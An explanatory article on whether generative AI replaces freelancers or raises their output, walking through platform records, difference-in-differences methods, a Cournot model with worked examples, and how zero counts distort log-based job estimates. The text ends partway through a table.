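# Does generative AI replace freelancers or raise their output? What job counts, prices, hourly rates and ratings can show

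## How freelance platforms record work, and the two effects AI can have

Online freelance platforms, such as Upwork and Fiverr, are websites where clients hire people for short, usually remote jobs like translating a manual or building a website. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have used these platforms to study whether generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) takes work from freelancers or lets them do and earn more. The answer seems to depend on the occupation. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) found that translators on one large platform accepted fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers accepted more and earned more.

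Freelance platforms suit the question because work on them changes quickly. A salaried job bundles many tasks, and an employer cannot rewrite the contract every month, so early effects of AI may not show up in ordinary employment statistics, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out. Freelancers often finish several projects a month, and the platform records each one. The parts of that record, such as job counts and pay, can change separately. For example, a translator can accept as many jobs as before but earn less from each.

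### One job, from post to rating

A furniture maker that needs a German assembly manual translated into English can post a description of the work on Upwork, with either a budget for the whole job or an hourly rate. The post records demand at the client's opening price, before anyone has agreed to it, and some posts never lead to a hire.

Translators then send proposals. A proposal on Upwork contains the translator's price (a bid for the whole job, or an hourly rate), a time estimate, and a cover letter. Clients can also search profiles and invite particular translators. Each profile shows a posted hourly rate, which is an asking price and may differ from what clients pay. Once the client awards the contract and a translator takes it, the platform records an accepted job, which is separate from a post or a bid.

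What the platform records next depends on the type of contract. On a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a sum, and Upwork has the client deposit the money for the whole job, or for one stage of it, in escrow before work begins. After the translator delivers, the client has 14 days to approve the work or ask for changes. If the client does nothing, the platform releases the payment. The platform records a price and some dates but no hours, so no one can tell from the record whether the manual took three hours or thirty.

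On an hourly contract, the client and translator agree on a contracted hourly rate, and the translator logs time. Upwork's *How hourly contracts work* describes a desktop tracker that counts keystrokes and mouse clicks and takes several screenshots an hour. A client can add a bonus for hours the tracker missed or for good work, so the total payment may differ from logged hours times the contracted rate. The effective hourly rate is the total payment divided by the hours actually worked. It can't be calculated for most jobs, because 61 percent of the Upwork contracts that Siddiq and Zhang (2026) collected in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* were fixed-price rather than hourly.

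When a job ends, the client leaves a public rating of one to five stars and, optionally, a comment. Neither side sees the other's review until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed, according to Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract*. If the freelancer gives a full refund, the client's feedback does not appear on the freelancer's profile. Only feedback from paid contracts is displayed, according to Upwork's *Read Feedback*.

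Outside researchers usually see the later records in this sequence, because much of that information is on the freelancer's public profile. Qiao and colleagues collected work histories with job titles, dates, prices, ratings and comments. From these they built monthly measures of accepted jobs in the worker's main field, total earnings from those jobs, the share of all the worker's accepted jobs that were in that field, price per job, hourly rate and rating. They could not get all the posts in translation or web development because both markets exceeded the platform's retrieval limits. Siddiq and Zhang have 2.26 million contracts but no posts or proposals. Their profiles come from a March 2026 snapshot, so anyone who had closed an account by then is missing.

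Other studies start with the jobs that clients post. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, count job posts, which measure how much work clients asked for but not how much freelancers got. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, had unusually complete data from one platform, covering every post, bid and completed transaction from September 2021 to August 2023. They treat posts as demand and bids as supply. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and Upwork, can see more because they are insiders. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, they have the budgets and rates that clients posted and the hours that freelancers logged in the first 90 days after being hired.

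### Substitution and complementarity

Suppose the furniture maker pastes the manual into ChatGPT and never posts the job. This is substitution, where clients use AI in place of a freelancer, so demand for the freelancer's work falls. Now suppose the client posts the job, and the translator corrects a ChatGPT draft, finishes in two hours instead of five, and has time for a second manual. This is complementarity, where AI reduces the time or money a freelancer needs to do a job or raises the job's value, so the freelancer gains work or profit. Qiao and colleagues call substitution the displacement effect and complementarity the productivity effect, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) draws the same contrast.

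Both effects can affect the same translator in the same month, and the platform's records show only the combined result. When Qiao and colleagues report a displacement effect in translation, they mean that it was larger than the productivity effect, which may still have been present.

"Substitution" has a narrower meaning in production theory. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily a producer swaps one input for another when their relative price changes but output stays the same. If labour becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to AI, and firms respond by using 20 percent more AI per hour of labour, the elasticity is 2. This measure leaves out any new clients that cheaper work brings in, because it holds output fixed. A web developer who uses a model to write routine code is replacing their own hours with software, which a production theorist would call substitution. If lower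 costs then bring the developer more projects, the freelance studies count the same case as complementarity.

### Whose hands the tool is in

Clients can use the same chatbots as freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines clients' spending, using records from customers of Ramp, the expense-management firm where Stevens works. Of the businesses that were paying freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, more than half spent nothing on them three years later. Some would have stopped anyway, and because every firm in this group was hiring freelancers at the start, the share doing so could only stay the same or fall. The firms that had relied most heavily on freelancers cut back the most, though they also had the most room to cut. For each dollar they cut, they spent about 3 cents more on AI, compared with about 30 cents for the next-heaviest users. Neither figure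 includes what firms pay their own staff to run the tools.

Clients' own use of AI does not explain every change in the mix of work on Upwork. Chin and colleagues compared how common 63 categories of work are in ChatGPT conversations relative to Upwork posts. In 43 categories, share on Upwork changed as substitution would predict, falling for work relatively more common on ChatGPT and rising for work relatively more common on Upwork. The other 20 moved in the opposite direction.

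Freelancers use the tools too. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, and 21 of them used generative AI in their work. One, a student who builds websites, no longer writes 40 percent of the code by hand. Thirteen of the 21 also thought that AI was replacing freelance work. When clients and freelancers both have the tools, both effects can occur in a single negotiation. A search-engine specialist told Hasan that clients justify low offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." This can push the price down even if the client has never tried to do the work with AI. Another participant described clients who build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and hire a developer for the rest. The platform records one accepted job, although AI has already done part of the work. Only three of the 30 described price pressure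 directly, so the interviews show how it can happen but not how often.

Liu and colleagues add that AI can affect competition, because a freelancer whose jobs take less time with AI gets more out of each contract and may keep bidding in a market that is losing clients.

Platform records don't reliably show who used AI. Upwork's tracker, for example, does not log which applications a freelancer is running. Researchers therefore have to infer AI's effects from changes in jobs, prices and pay.

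### The arithmetic of earnings

Two equations connect them:

earnings = accepted jobs × average price per job

price per job = hours × effective hourly rate

Both are accounting identities, so they hold whatever AI does. For an average over several jobs, the second holds if the effective rate is total payment divided by total hours. Ana, a hypothetical translator, starts with ten jobs a month at $100 each, and then her earnings fall by 10 percent. The table gives four ways this could happen.

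| | Jobs | Hours per job | Effective hourly rate | Price per job | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 5 | $20 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Fewer jobs | 9 | 5 | $20 | $100 | $900 |
| Cheaper jobs, same hours | 10 | 5 | $18 | $90 | $900 |
| Smaller jobs | 10 | 4.5 | $20 | $90 | $900 |
| AI halves the hours | 10 | 2.5 | $36 | $90 | $900 |

A researcher who knows only Ana's earnings cannot tell these cases apart. Adding the number of jobs identifies the first case. If the contracts are fixed-price, the other three are all recorded as ten jobs at $90, though they are very different months for Ana. With cheaper jobs, she does the same work for less money. In the last row, she earns $100 less but has 25 more free hours, which she could use to work for other clients if she can find them.

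Real prices combine hours and rates in the same way. Chin and colleagues compared posts that involve AI skills or tools with other posts in the same category and month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for the AI posts, probably mostly because the projects were bigger. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, while freelancers on the AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours.

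The table does not include Ana's ratings because a rating is not a component of earnings. A five-star rating does not change what she was paid for the finished job, though it can affect how many clients choose her later and what they offer.

### Separating AI from everything else

Freelance work rises and falls with the season and the economy, so a plain before-and-after comparison would credit AI with all of it. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes as common in freelance studies. It takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group. Here are four invented numbers, for accepted jobs per 100 workers in a month:

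| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Construction designers | 40 | 36 | −4 |

The estimate is −10 − (−4) = −6 jobs. Most of the studies use logarithms to compare proportions instead. Translators kept 80 percent of their jobs and designers kept 90 percent. Since 0.8 / 0.9 is about 0.89, the estimated effect is a fall of about 11 percent.

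In practice researchers fit one regression to all workers and months at once. In simplified form it is

Y<sub>it</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> + τ<sub>t</sub> + β (Treated<sub>i</sub> × After<sub>t</sub>) + ε<sub>it</sub>

where Y is the outcome for worker i in month t, η absorbs whatever is permanently different about that worker, τ absorbs whatever happened to everyone in that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is the difference-in-differences. It measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Qiao and colleagues, who do use construction designers as their comparison, found no significant divergence in the months before the release. That is reassuring, but it cannot show what would have happened afterwards, and a positive β can come from a bad year for the comparison group as easily as from a good one for the treated group.

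In many studies, researchers use an AI exposure score to decide which workers count as affected. The score estimates how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. Siddiq and Zhang's version is the share of tasks for which a model alone could cut the time by at least half without lowering quality. It is 0.02 for photography, 0.20 for accounting and 0.80 for legal translation. A high score could mean that AI replaces freelancers or that it raises their output, because clients and freelancers can both use the faster method.

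Nearly all studies divide their data at 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The launch was sudden, and ChatGPT had around 100 million users within a couple of months. Neither freelancers nor their clients chose the timing, so changes in how they were doing cannot have caused it. Image generators such as Midjourney had come out earlier that year. Hui and colleagues study those releases as separate events, and Liu and colleagues drop image-related jobs from their main analysis.

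The release came at the end of November 2022, which makes it hard to divide monthly or quarterly data into "before" and "after". Liu and colleagues start the "after" period in December. Qiao and colleagues leave out November and December because of the holidays and possible anticipation. Siddiq and Zhang count the whole fourth quarter of 2022 as "after", which dilutes the estimate for that quarter. Stevens, who misdates the release to October, starts the "after" period a quarter earlier than Siddiq and Zhang.

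A larger problem is that the date marks when the tool became available, not when people began to use it, and better models kept coming out. Qiao and colleagues' data end in October 2023, so they include months after GPT-4's release that March. Siddiq and Zhang's data run to March 2026, so their estimate covers more than three years of successive models, not just the original ChatGPT.

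## What economic theory predicts for each measure

Qiao and colleagues explain their opposite results for translators and web developers with a small model of a freelance market. They use it to predict job counts, profit and, in part, revenue. They do not derive predictions for price and hourly pay, although these follow from the same equations.

### A market of identical freelancers

The model has n freelancers who all offer the same service, such as translating a manual. The share of a job's tasks that AI can complete is a, which ranges from 0 to 1. Without AI, each job costs the freelancer c, mostly the value of their time. The productivity effect is the fall in this cost to (1 − a)c with AI. If AI can do a quarter of the tasks, for example, the cost falls by a quarter.

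On the clients' side, the price depends on how many jobs all the freelancers together take on:

p = S(a) − b × total jobs

S(a), the "market potential", is the most any client would pay, and b is how far the price must drop to sell one more job. As AI improves, more clients use it instead of hiring, so S(a) falls (the displacement effect).

The freelancers compete in the way the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described in the nineteenth century. Each one decides how many jobs, q, to take, expecting the others to stick to their own numbers. One more job brings in its price minus its cost, but it also lowers the price of all the freelancer's jobs by b. The freelancer stops when the gain equals the loss:

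p − (1 − a)c = bq

Since the freelancers are identical, total jobs are nq. Substituting this into the price equation gives the number of jobs per freelancer:

q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

When a rises slightly, the numerator changes in proportion to S′(a) + c, where c is the saving on cost and S′(a), the slope of S, is negative and measures the loss of demand. Jobs per freelancer rise as long as the saving exceeds the loss of demand. Qiao and colleagues assume that demand falls slowly at first and then faster, so that the loss is smaller than c at a = 0 and larger than c at a = 1. At some point in between, which they call the inflection point, S′(a) + c = 0. They call the range before it the honeymoon phase and the range after it the substitution phase. Profit equals bq², so it peaks at the same point.

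Putting q back into the price equation gives the price per job:

p = [S(a) + n(1 − a)c] / (n + 1)

Both S(a) and (1 − a)c fall as AI improves, so the price falls both before and after the inflection point. In the honeymoon phase, it falls mainly because competing freelancers pass their savings on to clients. A falling price therefore doesn't prove that clients are replacing freelancers.

### A worked example

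In this example, S(a) = 100 − 60a², c = $40, b = 1 and n = 4. The slope of S is −120a, so the inflection point is at a = 1/3, where 120a = 40. A job takes five hours without AI, and the freelancer's only cost is time, worth $8 an hour. These figures are calculated from the model, not estimated from platform data.

| Per freelancer | No AI (a = 0) | Inflection point (a = 1/3) | Advanced AI (a = 0.8) |
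|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 12 | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| Price per job | $52 | $40 | $18.70 |
| Revenue | $624 | $533 | $201 |
| Cost per job | $40 | $26.70 | $8 |
| Profit | $144 | $178 | $115 |
| Hours per job | 5 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Pay per hour | $10.40 | $12 | $18.70 |
| Total hours | 60 | 44.4 | 10.7 |

Only the job count and profit rise and then fall. Price and total hours fall throughout, and pay per hour rises throughout. At a = 1/3, jobs and profit are at their highest, but revenue is down 15 percent.

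Advanced AI frees 49 of the freelancer's hours but reduces their revenue by $423. The profit figure values each freed hour at $8, so it is too high if they can't fill those hours.

Some of these patterns depend on the example's numbers, but pay per hour rises in both phases for any S that falls at an increasing rate, provided some demand is left at a = 1. Qiao and colleagues show that revenue falls after the inflection point but leave its direction before that open. In the example, revenue rises by 25 cents at the very start and then declines. If the market potential started at $70 instead of $100, both revenue and total hours would rise at first, because the same saving would produce a larger percentage increase in jobs.

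In the model, the price falls, so revenue cannot grow by a larger percentage than jobs. Qiao and colleagues estimate that web developers' earnings rose far more than their job counts, which does not fit the model if both estimates are taken at face value.

### Locating the inflection point from job counts

If jobs per freelancer fall after AI improves, AI must be past the inflection point, because jobs only rise before it. But a rise in jobs does not show that AI is still short of that point. In the example, a jump from a = 0 to a = 0.6 goes well past the inflection point, yet each freelancer has 12.5 jobs afterward, up from 12. Jobs drop below their starting level only beyond a = 2/3. Qiao and colleagues infer from web developers' gains that AI had probably not reached the inflection point in that field. But it could already have passed it, in which case the next improvement would leave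 developers with less work.

The model also implies that a market can go from gains to losses as AI improves, but not from losses to gains. Qiao and colleagues treat GPT-4's release as a second improvement and estimate the effect of each improvement in 13 markets. No market lost jobs after the first and gained them after the second. This is weak support, because only the three markets that lost jobs after the first improvement could have contradicted the prediction. They classify four other markets as having gone from gains to losses. The change in job counts after the second improvement was statistically indistinguishable from zero in two of those markets and significant only at the 10 percent level in the other two.

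The one-way rule depends on clients leaving faster as AI gets better. Qiao and colleagues give three reasons to expect this: satisfied users recommend AI to others, know-how spreads, and companies build specialised software once the models are good enough. But the clients most willing to switch might leave immediately while the rest stay. Demand would then drop quickly and level off, and jobs could fall first and recover later. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say where any occupation's inflection point lies.

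### Different workers, new workers and better work

Real freelancers differ, and some do not use AI. Suppose that at a = 1/3 three of the four freelancers in the example use it and the fourth does not. The three now take 16 jobs each, and the fourth takes 2.7, down from 12. The average still rises, to 12.7. So even in the honeymoon phase, freelancers who don't use AI can lose most of their work while the average goes up.

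Qiao and colleagues find that web developers in the United States gained more than those elsewhere, which they attribute to better access to ChatGPT and more familiarity with it. They also find that experienced translators lost more jobs than less experienced ones. They suggest that experience no longer gives much advantage, or that experienced translators expected trouble and left, but neither explanation follows from the model, which does not include experience.

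The model also fixes the number of freelancers, although people can join or leave a platform easily. Suppose instead that they join or leave until each freelancer's profit is back at $144, the amount they could make elsewhere. Because profit is bq², each freelancer then has 12 jobs whatever AI can do. The number of freelancers does change, from 4 to about 4.6 at a = 1/3 and about 3.5 at a = 0.8. The inflection point still appears in the market's total jobs, but not in jobs per freelancer. The price falls dollar for dollar with the cost of a job.

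Most markets probably fall between these cases, because newcomers need time to build a profile. Qiao and colleagues' main sample includes only people who had accepted a job before November 2022, so it leaves out newcomers but still reflects any work they take from existing freelancers. For 11 other markets, the researchers could also count all the jobs freelancers took, and in each market the total moved in the same direction as the number of jobs per worker.

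Finally, the model assumes that AI lowers the cost of a job without improving the result. But a web developer might use AI to build a site that clients value more, which would raise S. By the price equation, the price would rise only if S increased by more than n times the saving on cost. With four freelancers and a $4 saving, what clients will pay would have to increase by more than $16, and with more competitors it would have to increase further. A rising price for the same kind of job would therefore be good evidence that AI had made the work more valuable, if nothing else had raised demand or driven freelancers out.

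### Reading price and quantity together

Economists often combine price and quantity to work out whether a change came from buyers or sellers. If demand slopes down and supply slopes up, each combination requires a particular shift:

| Price | Quantity | What must have happened | How AI could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Demand fell | Clients translate with ChatGPT |
| Up | Up | Demand rose | Clients start projects with AI and hire developers to finish them |
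| Down | Up | Supply grew | Freelancers work faster, or newcomers join |
| Up | Down | Supply shrank | Fewer people can do the work that remains |

This test separates the two phases of the Cournot model. Price falls in both phases, but quantity rises in the honeymoon phase and falls in the substitution phase. The test shows only whether supply or demand must have shifted, and the other may have shifted too. In the example, price and quantity both fall between a = 1/3 and a = 0.8, so demand must have fallen, but about 70 percent of the price drop comes from lower costs.

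Whether supply appears to grow or shrink in the honeymoon phase also depends on the unit. The price per job drops from $52 to $40 while each freelancer's jobs rise from 12 to 13.3, which looks like growing supply. But hourly pay rises from $10.40 to $12 while each freelancer's hours drop from 60 to 44, which looks like shrinking supply. Jobs are the better unit when AI changes how long the work takes, because clients are paying for a finished manual, not the translator's time.

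The number of jobs is a reliable measure of quantity only if jobs stay about the same size. Suppose clients start translating short manuals with ChatGPT and hire people only for long ones. The number of jobs falls and the average price per job rises. In the test, this composition effect would look like shrinking supply, even though demand fell. The test also requires totals for the whole market, which studies that follow individual workers may not have.

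### When automation takes the easy tasks, or the hard ones

The Cournot model's predictions depend on how many tasks AI can do but not on which ones. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that whether pay rises or falls can depend on which kind of task is automated. Their evidence comes from earlier automation, mostly by computers, rather than from generative AI.

In one model, workers can do any task at or below their level of expertise and none above it. Everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. If machines take over the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones and produce more, while outsiders still can't enter, so pay rises. If machines take over the hard tasks, more people qualify for the remaining work, and pay tends to fall.

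Computers took over much of accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost more of their expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations, using the rarity of the words in task descriptions to measure expertise.

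They also find that occupations with a net loss of tasks tend to shrink, whatever kind of task they lose. They compare a change in the number of tasks to a shift in demand, and a change in the expertise required to a shift in supply.

In their formal model, automation starts with an occupation's easiest tasks and moves to harder ones. Pay rises until machines can do the hardest task, then drops suddenly. Employment stays flat until that point and then jumps, because anyone can now do the work. In Qiao and colleagues' model, by contrast, freelancers have less work after the inflection point.

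Because employment is flat before the jump, an occupation that loses easy tasks shrinks only relative to others. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) accordingly predict flat or falling employment for such an occupation. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the accounting clerks may instead have become so productive that employers needed fewer of them. The model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly when it gets cheaper.

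The predicted change in a translator's hourly pay depends on which tasks AI leaves to the translator. Pay should rise if the remaining work is checking legal terms in a draft contract, because fewer people can do that, and fall if it is pasting finished text into a layout, which almost anyone can do. The theory probably fits freelance platforms less well than ordinary jobs, because it relies on the same person doing all the tasks that remain. A client on Upwork can post the checking and the layout as separate jobs.

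Newcomers may gain even where existing workers lose. In Autor and Thompson's model, removing an expertise barrier to a job raises pay for entrants and lowers it for existing workers. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models AI that simplifies tasks as well as automating them. Simplification lets lower-skill workers compete for jobs they could not get before, and average wages across the economy rise in all the paper's scenarios. A study that follows only freelancers who were active before ChatGPT would measure existing workers' losses but miss newcomers' gains.

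### When workers become interchangeable

Technology can also lower pay without taking over any tasks, according to Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*. In their model, what a worker produces is

output = z<sup>s</sup> × ω<sup>1−s</sup>

where z is the quality of the employer's standard technology, ω is the worker's aptitude for that particular job, and s is the share of tasks that the employer has standardised. Suppose z is 4 and two workers have aptitudes of 1 and 4. With no standardisation, they produce 1 and 4. When half the tasks are standardised, they produce 2 and 4, and when all of them are, both produce 4. The employer then has no reason to prefer either one.

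An employer willing to hire almost anyone can fill a position quickly and has less need to offer good pay. Once standardisation has gone far enough, employers with good technology see output per worker rise while their average wage falls. Fukui and colleagues fit the model to the growth of very large American firms since 1980. In the fitted model, firms with more than 10,000 employees raise their level of standardisation, s, from 0.5 to about 0.63, their output per worker rises by more than 25 percent, and their wages fall by about 8 percent.

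Generative AI could have a similar effect if it brings weaker freelancers up to the standard of stronger ones, and Siddiq and Zhang report signs of this on Upwork. Their results also count against the assumption that workers are identical, because clients could not start treating freelancers as more alike if they already saw them as identical.

Kim (2026) points out in *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”* that standardisation lowers wages through employers' bargaining power only if jobs are durable, meaning that a position keeps its value while empty. When jobs are less durable, wages in the model still fall with standardisation, but because employers accept less suitable workers and get less output from them. A single manual that the furniture maker needs by Friday is closer to this second case, while a company that sends out translations every week has something more like a durable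 job.

Workers' share of output also depends on which employers standardise. If all employers are alike and standardise equally, a worker who leaves one can easily find another, and workers' share does not change. Fukui and colleagues compare this worker to a McDonald's employee who can threaten to go to Burger King. Clients on a freelance platform can mostly use the same chatbots, so their bargaining power may grow less than that of the large firms in the fitted model.

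### The predictions side by side

None of these theories directly covers the share of a worker's jobs in their main field. A simple extension gives each freelancer in the Cournot example four jobs a month in another field that AI does not affect. The main field's share then rises and falls with its job count, from 75 percent to 77 percent at the inflection point, then to 73 percent at a = 0.8. But the freelancer also has more free time in both phases. If they use it to take more jobs in the other field, the share could fall even while translation work is growing.

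Ratings have no role in the Cournot model because it assumes that quality is fixed. If AI makes freelancers' work more alike, as in commoditization, ratings should move closer together and a high rating should bring in less extra work. This prediction is an inference from the theory, since Fukui and colleagues do not model ratings.

The theories' predictions differ most clearly for the effective hourly rate. It rises in both phases of the Cournot model and when automation replaces easy tasks, but tends to fall when automation replaces hard tasks or workers become interchangeable. The rate in an hourly contract may not change in the same way. If a translator who charges $20 an hour finishes in half the time, the client pays half as much and the rate stays at $20.

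In the table, the Cournot predictions treat a freelancer's costs as time. The two "Expertise" columns describe changes relative to other occupations. "Open" means the theory allows either direction or does not cover the measure.

| Measure | Cournot, before inflection point | Cournot, after inflection point | Expertise, easy tasks automated | Expertise, hard tasks automated | Commoditization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
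| Accepted jobs per worker | Up | Down | Open | Open | Open |
| Total work or workers in the field | Up | Down | Flat or down | Up | Up at firms that standardise |
| Focal share | Up if other work is unchanged | Down if other work is unchanged | Open | Open | Open |
| Price per job | Down | Down | Open | Down | Down |
| Effective hourly rate | Up | Up | Up | Flat or down | Down |
| Earnings per worker | Open | Down | Up | Flat or down | Open |
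| Client ratings | No change | No change | Open | Open | Closer together |

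## The number of accepted jobs

In the Cournot model, only job counts and profit rise before the inflection point and fall after it. Platforms do not record profit, so researchers rely heavily on job counts to tell complementarity from substitution. Some studies count the jobs clients post and others count the jobs freelancers accept, either per freelancer or for a whole market. Most also take logarithms of counts that are often zero, so a published percentage can be several times too small.

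### Matching freelancers with construction designers

Qiao and colleagues used the platform's categories to find 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers, and collected their work histories. They kept only those who had accepted a job before November 2022, which left 5,734 translators, 10,778 web developers and 5,418 designers. One job at any earlier date was enough, so some of these people may have been inactive for years.

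The data have one row per worker per month, from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023. A job counts toward the month in which the worker accepted it, even if the work finished later. All five measures cover focal jobs, meaning jobs in the worker's main field.

| Measure | Definition for one worker in one month | Value if the worker accepts no focal job | Translator-months with a value |
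|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted jobs | Number of focal jobs accepted | 0 | 91,744 |
| Focal share | Focal jobs divided by all jobs accepted | 0 | 91,744 |
| Price per job | Average price of those focal jobs | Missing | 17,449 |
| Hourly rate | Average hourly rate of those focal jobs | Missing | 4,793 |
| Client rating | Average rating of those focal jobs | Missing | 9,726 |

The researchers also add up each worker's monthly earnings from focal jobs, counting months without any as zero. The translators accepted at least one translation job in only 19 percent of their months. In these active months, they accepted 2.3 on average.

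Translators and construction designers differ in ways that could affect their later job counts, so the researchers matched them. They used each worker's experience, number of focal jobs, average price, hourly rate and rating before ChatGPT to estimate a propensity score, which is the probability that someone with that record is a translator rather than a designer. They paired each translator with the designer whose score was closest, and dropped translators who had no designer within 0.0002 of their score. They matched web developers in the same way, with a stricter limit.

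Matching kept 2,276 workers for the translation comparison and 3,139 for web development, about a fifth of those available in each case. The matched groups look alike on all five facts, but the matched web developers' typical past job paid about $610, compared with about $1,030 for web developers before matching. They were matched to construction designers, whose jobs are cheaper, so the results apply mainly to developers with fairly small projects.

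### Losses for translators, gains for developers

Qiao and colleagues estimate that accepted jobs fell 9.0 percent for translators and rose 6.4 percent for web developers (difference-in-differences coefficients of −0.094 and +0.062 on the logarithm of accepted jobs). They repeated the analysis in 11 other fields and found losses in two, business writing (−0.079) and language tutoring and interpretation (−0.071). The other nine gained, from +0.055 in information security to +0.214 in photography. The photography result is odd because ChatGPT can do very little of that work. A bad year for construction designers, the comparison group, may partly explain it.

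The translators' losses grew over time. Their monthly coefficient was −0.077 in January 2023 and −0.123 in October, while the developers' stayed between 0.044 and 0.084. The researchers suggest that clients needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator, whereas developers could use it immediately. Better models may also have contributed. When the researchers estimate GPT-4's effect separately, they get −0.074 for translators after ChatGPT's release and a further −0.025 after GPT-4's, though the second is significant only at the 10 percent level.

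January to April appear only in the "after" period, so if translation is always slow in those months and construction design is not, the seasonal drop would look like an effect of AI. Comparing May to October 2023 with the same months of 2022 avoids this. The monthly coefficients then give about −0.10 for translators and +0.06 for developers, so the season does not explain the results.

The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. When the researchers allow each market its own time trend, the coefficients shrink to −0.064 for translators and +0.042 for developers. They also used a synthetic control, which compares translators with a weighted blend of designers whose job counts followed a similar path before ChatGPT. This gives estimates of −0.055 for translators and +0.038 for developers.

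### Why "9 percent" could mean 30

If a regression uses the logarithm of jobs, a coefficient β corresponds to a percentage change of e<sup>β</sup> − 1. For translators, e<sup>−0.094</sup> − 1 is −9.0 percent, which is the published figure. But zero has no logarithm, and translators accepted no translation jobs in 81 percent of their months. The regression has 36,416 observations, one for each of the 2,276 matched workers in each of the 16 months, so the researchers did not drop the months without jobs. They must therefore have added a constant, presumably the usual 1, to the count before taking the logarithm. A much smaller constant would have made the coefficients much larger, because going from one job to none would change the logarithm more.

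If the constant is 1, the 9.0 percent is a fall in "jobs plus one". For someone with 100 jobs a month, this makes almost no difference. But translators in the full sample averaged only 0.433 jobs a month:

- Jobs plus one, before: 1 + 0.433 = 1.433
- Jobs plus one, after: 1.433 × e<sup>−0.094</sup> = 1.304
- Jobs, after: 1.304 − 1 = 0.304
- Change in jobs: 0.304 / 0.433 − 1 = −30 percent

In general, if the average number of jobs is m, the published percentage has to be multiplied by (1 + m)/m. The smaller the average, the larger the correction:

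| Average jobs a month | Change in jobs when β = −0.094 |
|---|---|
| 100 | −9% |
| 2 | −13% |
| 1 | −18% |
| 0.6 | −24% |
| 0.433 | −30% |

The 30 percent figure is rough and could be too high or too low. The matched translators probably averaged more than 0.433 jobs a month, because matching required a past price, hourly rate and rating, and people who have barely worked often lack one of these. A higher average would make the estimated percentage fall smaller. But the calculation also treats every month as an average month, when most months have no jobs and a few have several. Jobs can't fall in a month that would have had none, so if AI takes the same share of everyone's jobs, that share has to be larger to produce the same coefficient.

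The same calculation turns the web developers' 6.4 percent gain into about 22 percent, since they averaged 0.399 jobs a month.

Liu and colleagues also add 1 before taking logarithms, and their results show how zeros affect these estimates. Their main analysis counts posts by month. When they count the same posts by week, many more counts are zero, and the coefficient shrinks from −0.221 to −0.181. They warn against reading the weekly coefficients as percentages.

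Zeros can also distort comparisons between groups. Qiao and colleagues find that experienced translators lost more, based on a coefficient of −0.146 for translators with an above-median number of earlier jobs and −0.044 for the rest. But experienced translators presumably had more jobs a month to begin with. Suppose they averaged 0.8 and the others 0.2, and both groups lost a quarter of their jobs. The coefficients would be ln(1.6/1.8) = −0.118 and ln(1.15/1.2) = −0.043. Much of the reported gap could therefore appear even if both groups had lost the same share of their jobs to AI.

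### Jobs per worker and jobs in the market

Jobs per worker can fall without the whole market shrinking by the same amount. For the 11 additional fields, Qiao and colleagues measure the market total as the number of fulfilled posts (posted jobs that someone was hired to do) in each week from January 2022 to October 2023. The table gives the coefficients for six of these fields.

| Field | Accepted jobs per worker | Fulfilled posts in the whole market |
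|---|---|---|
| Business writing | −0.079 | −0.276 |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −0.071 | −0.196 |
| Information security | +0.055 | +0.197 |
| Project management | +0.100 | +0.257 |
| Photography | +0.214 | +0.251 |
| Marketing strategy | +0.191 | +0.057 |

In 10 of the 11 fields, the market coefficient is further from zero than the per-worker one, probably mainly because of the zeros. A market of 1,000 freelancers as active as the translators would fill about 100 jobs a week, so adding 1 would hardly matter. The market coefficient of −0.276 for business writing therefore means a fall of about 24 percent. If business writers averaged 0.4 jobs a month, their per-worker coefficient of −0.079 would mean a fall of about 27 percent per worker, so the two coefficients could describe the same decline.

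The exception is marketing, where the per-worker coefficient would mean a gain of about 74 percent for a worker with 0.4 jobs a month, while fulfilled posts in the whole market rose by only about 6 percent. Existing marketers might have taken work that would otherwise have gone to newcomers. The two estimates also cover different months, and the per-worker estimate uses only matched workers. Each market estimate also appears to compare only the field in question with construction design, so anything else that affected either market would count as an effect of ChatGPT.

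Even with perfect data, the two kinds of count can diverge when people join or leave. Suppose 100 translators share 40 jobs a month before ChatGPT, and the market then shrinks by a quarter, to 30 jobs. A study that follows the original translators could find any of these results:

| What happens | Jobs of the translators in the study | Estimated change |
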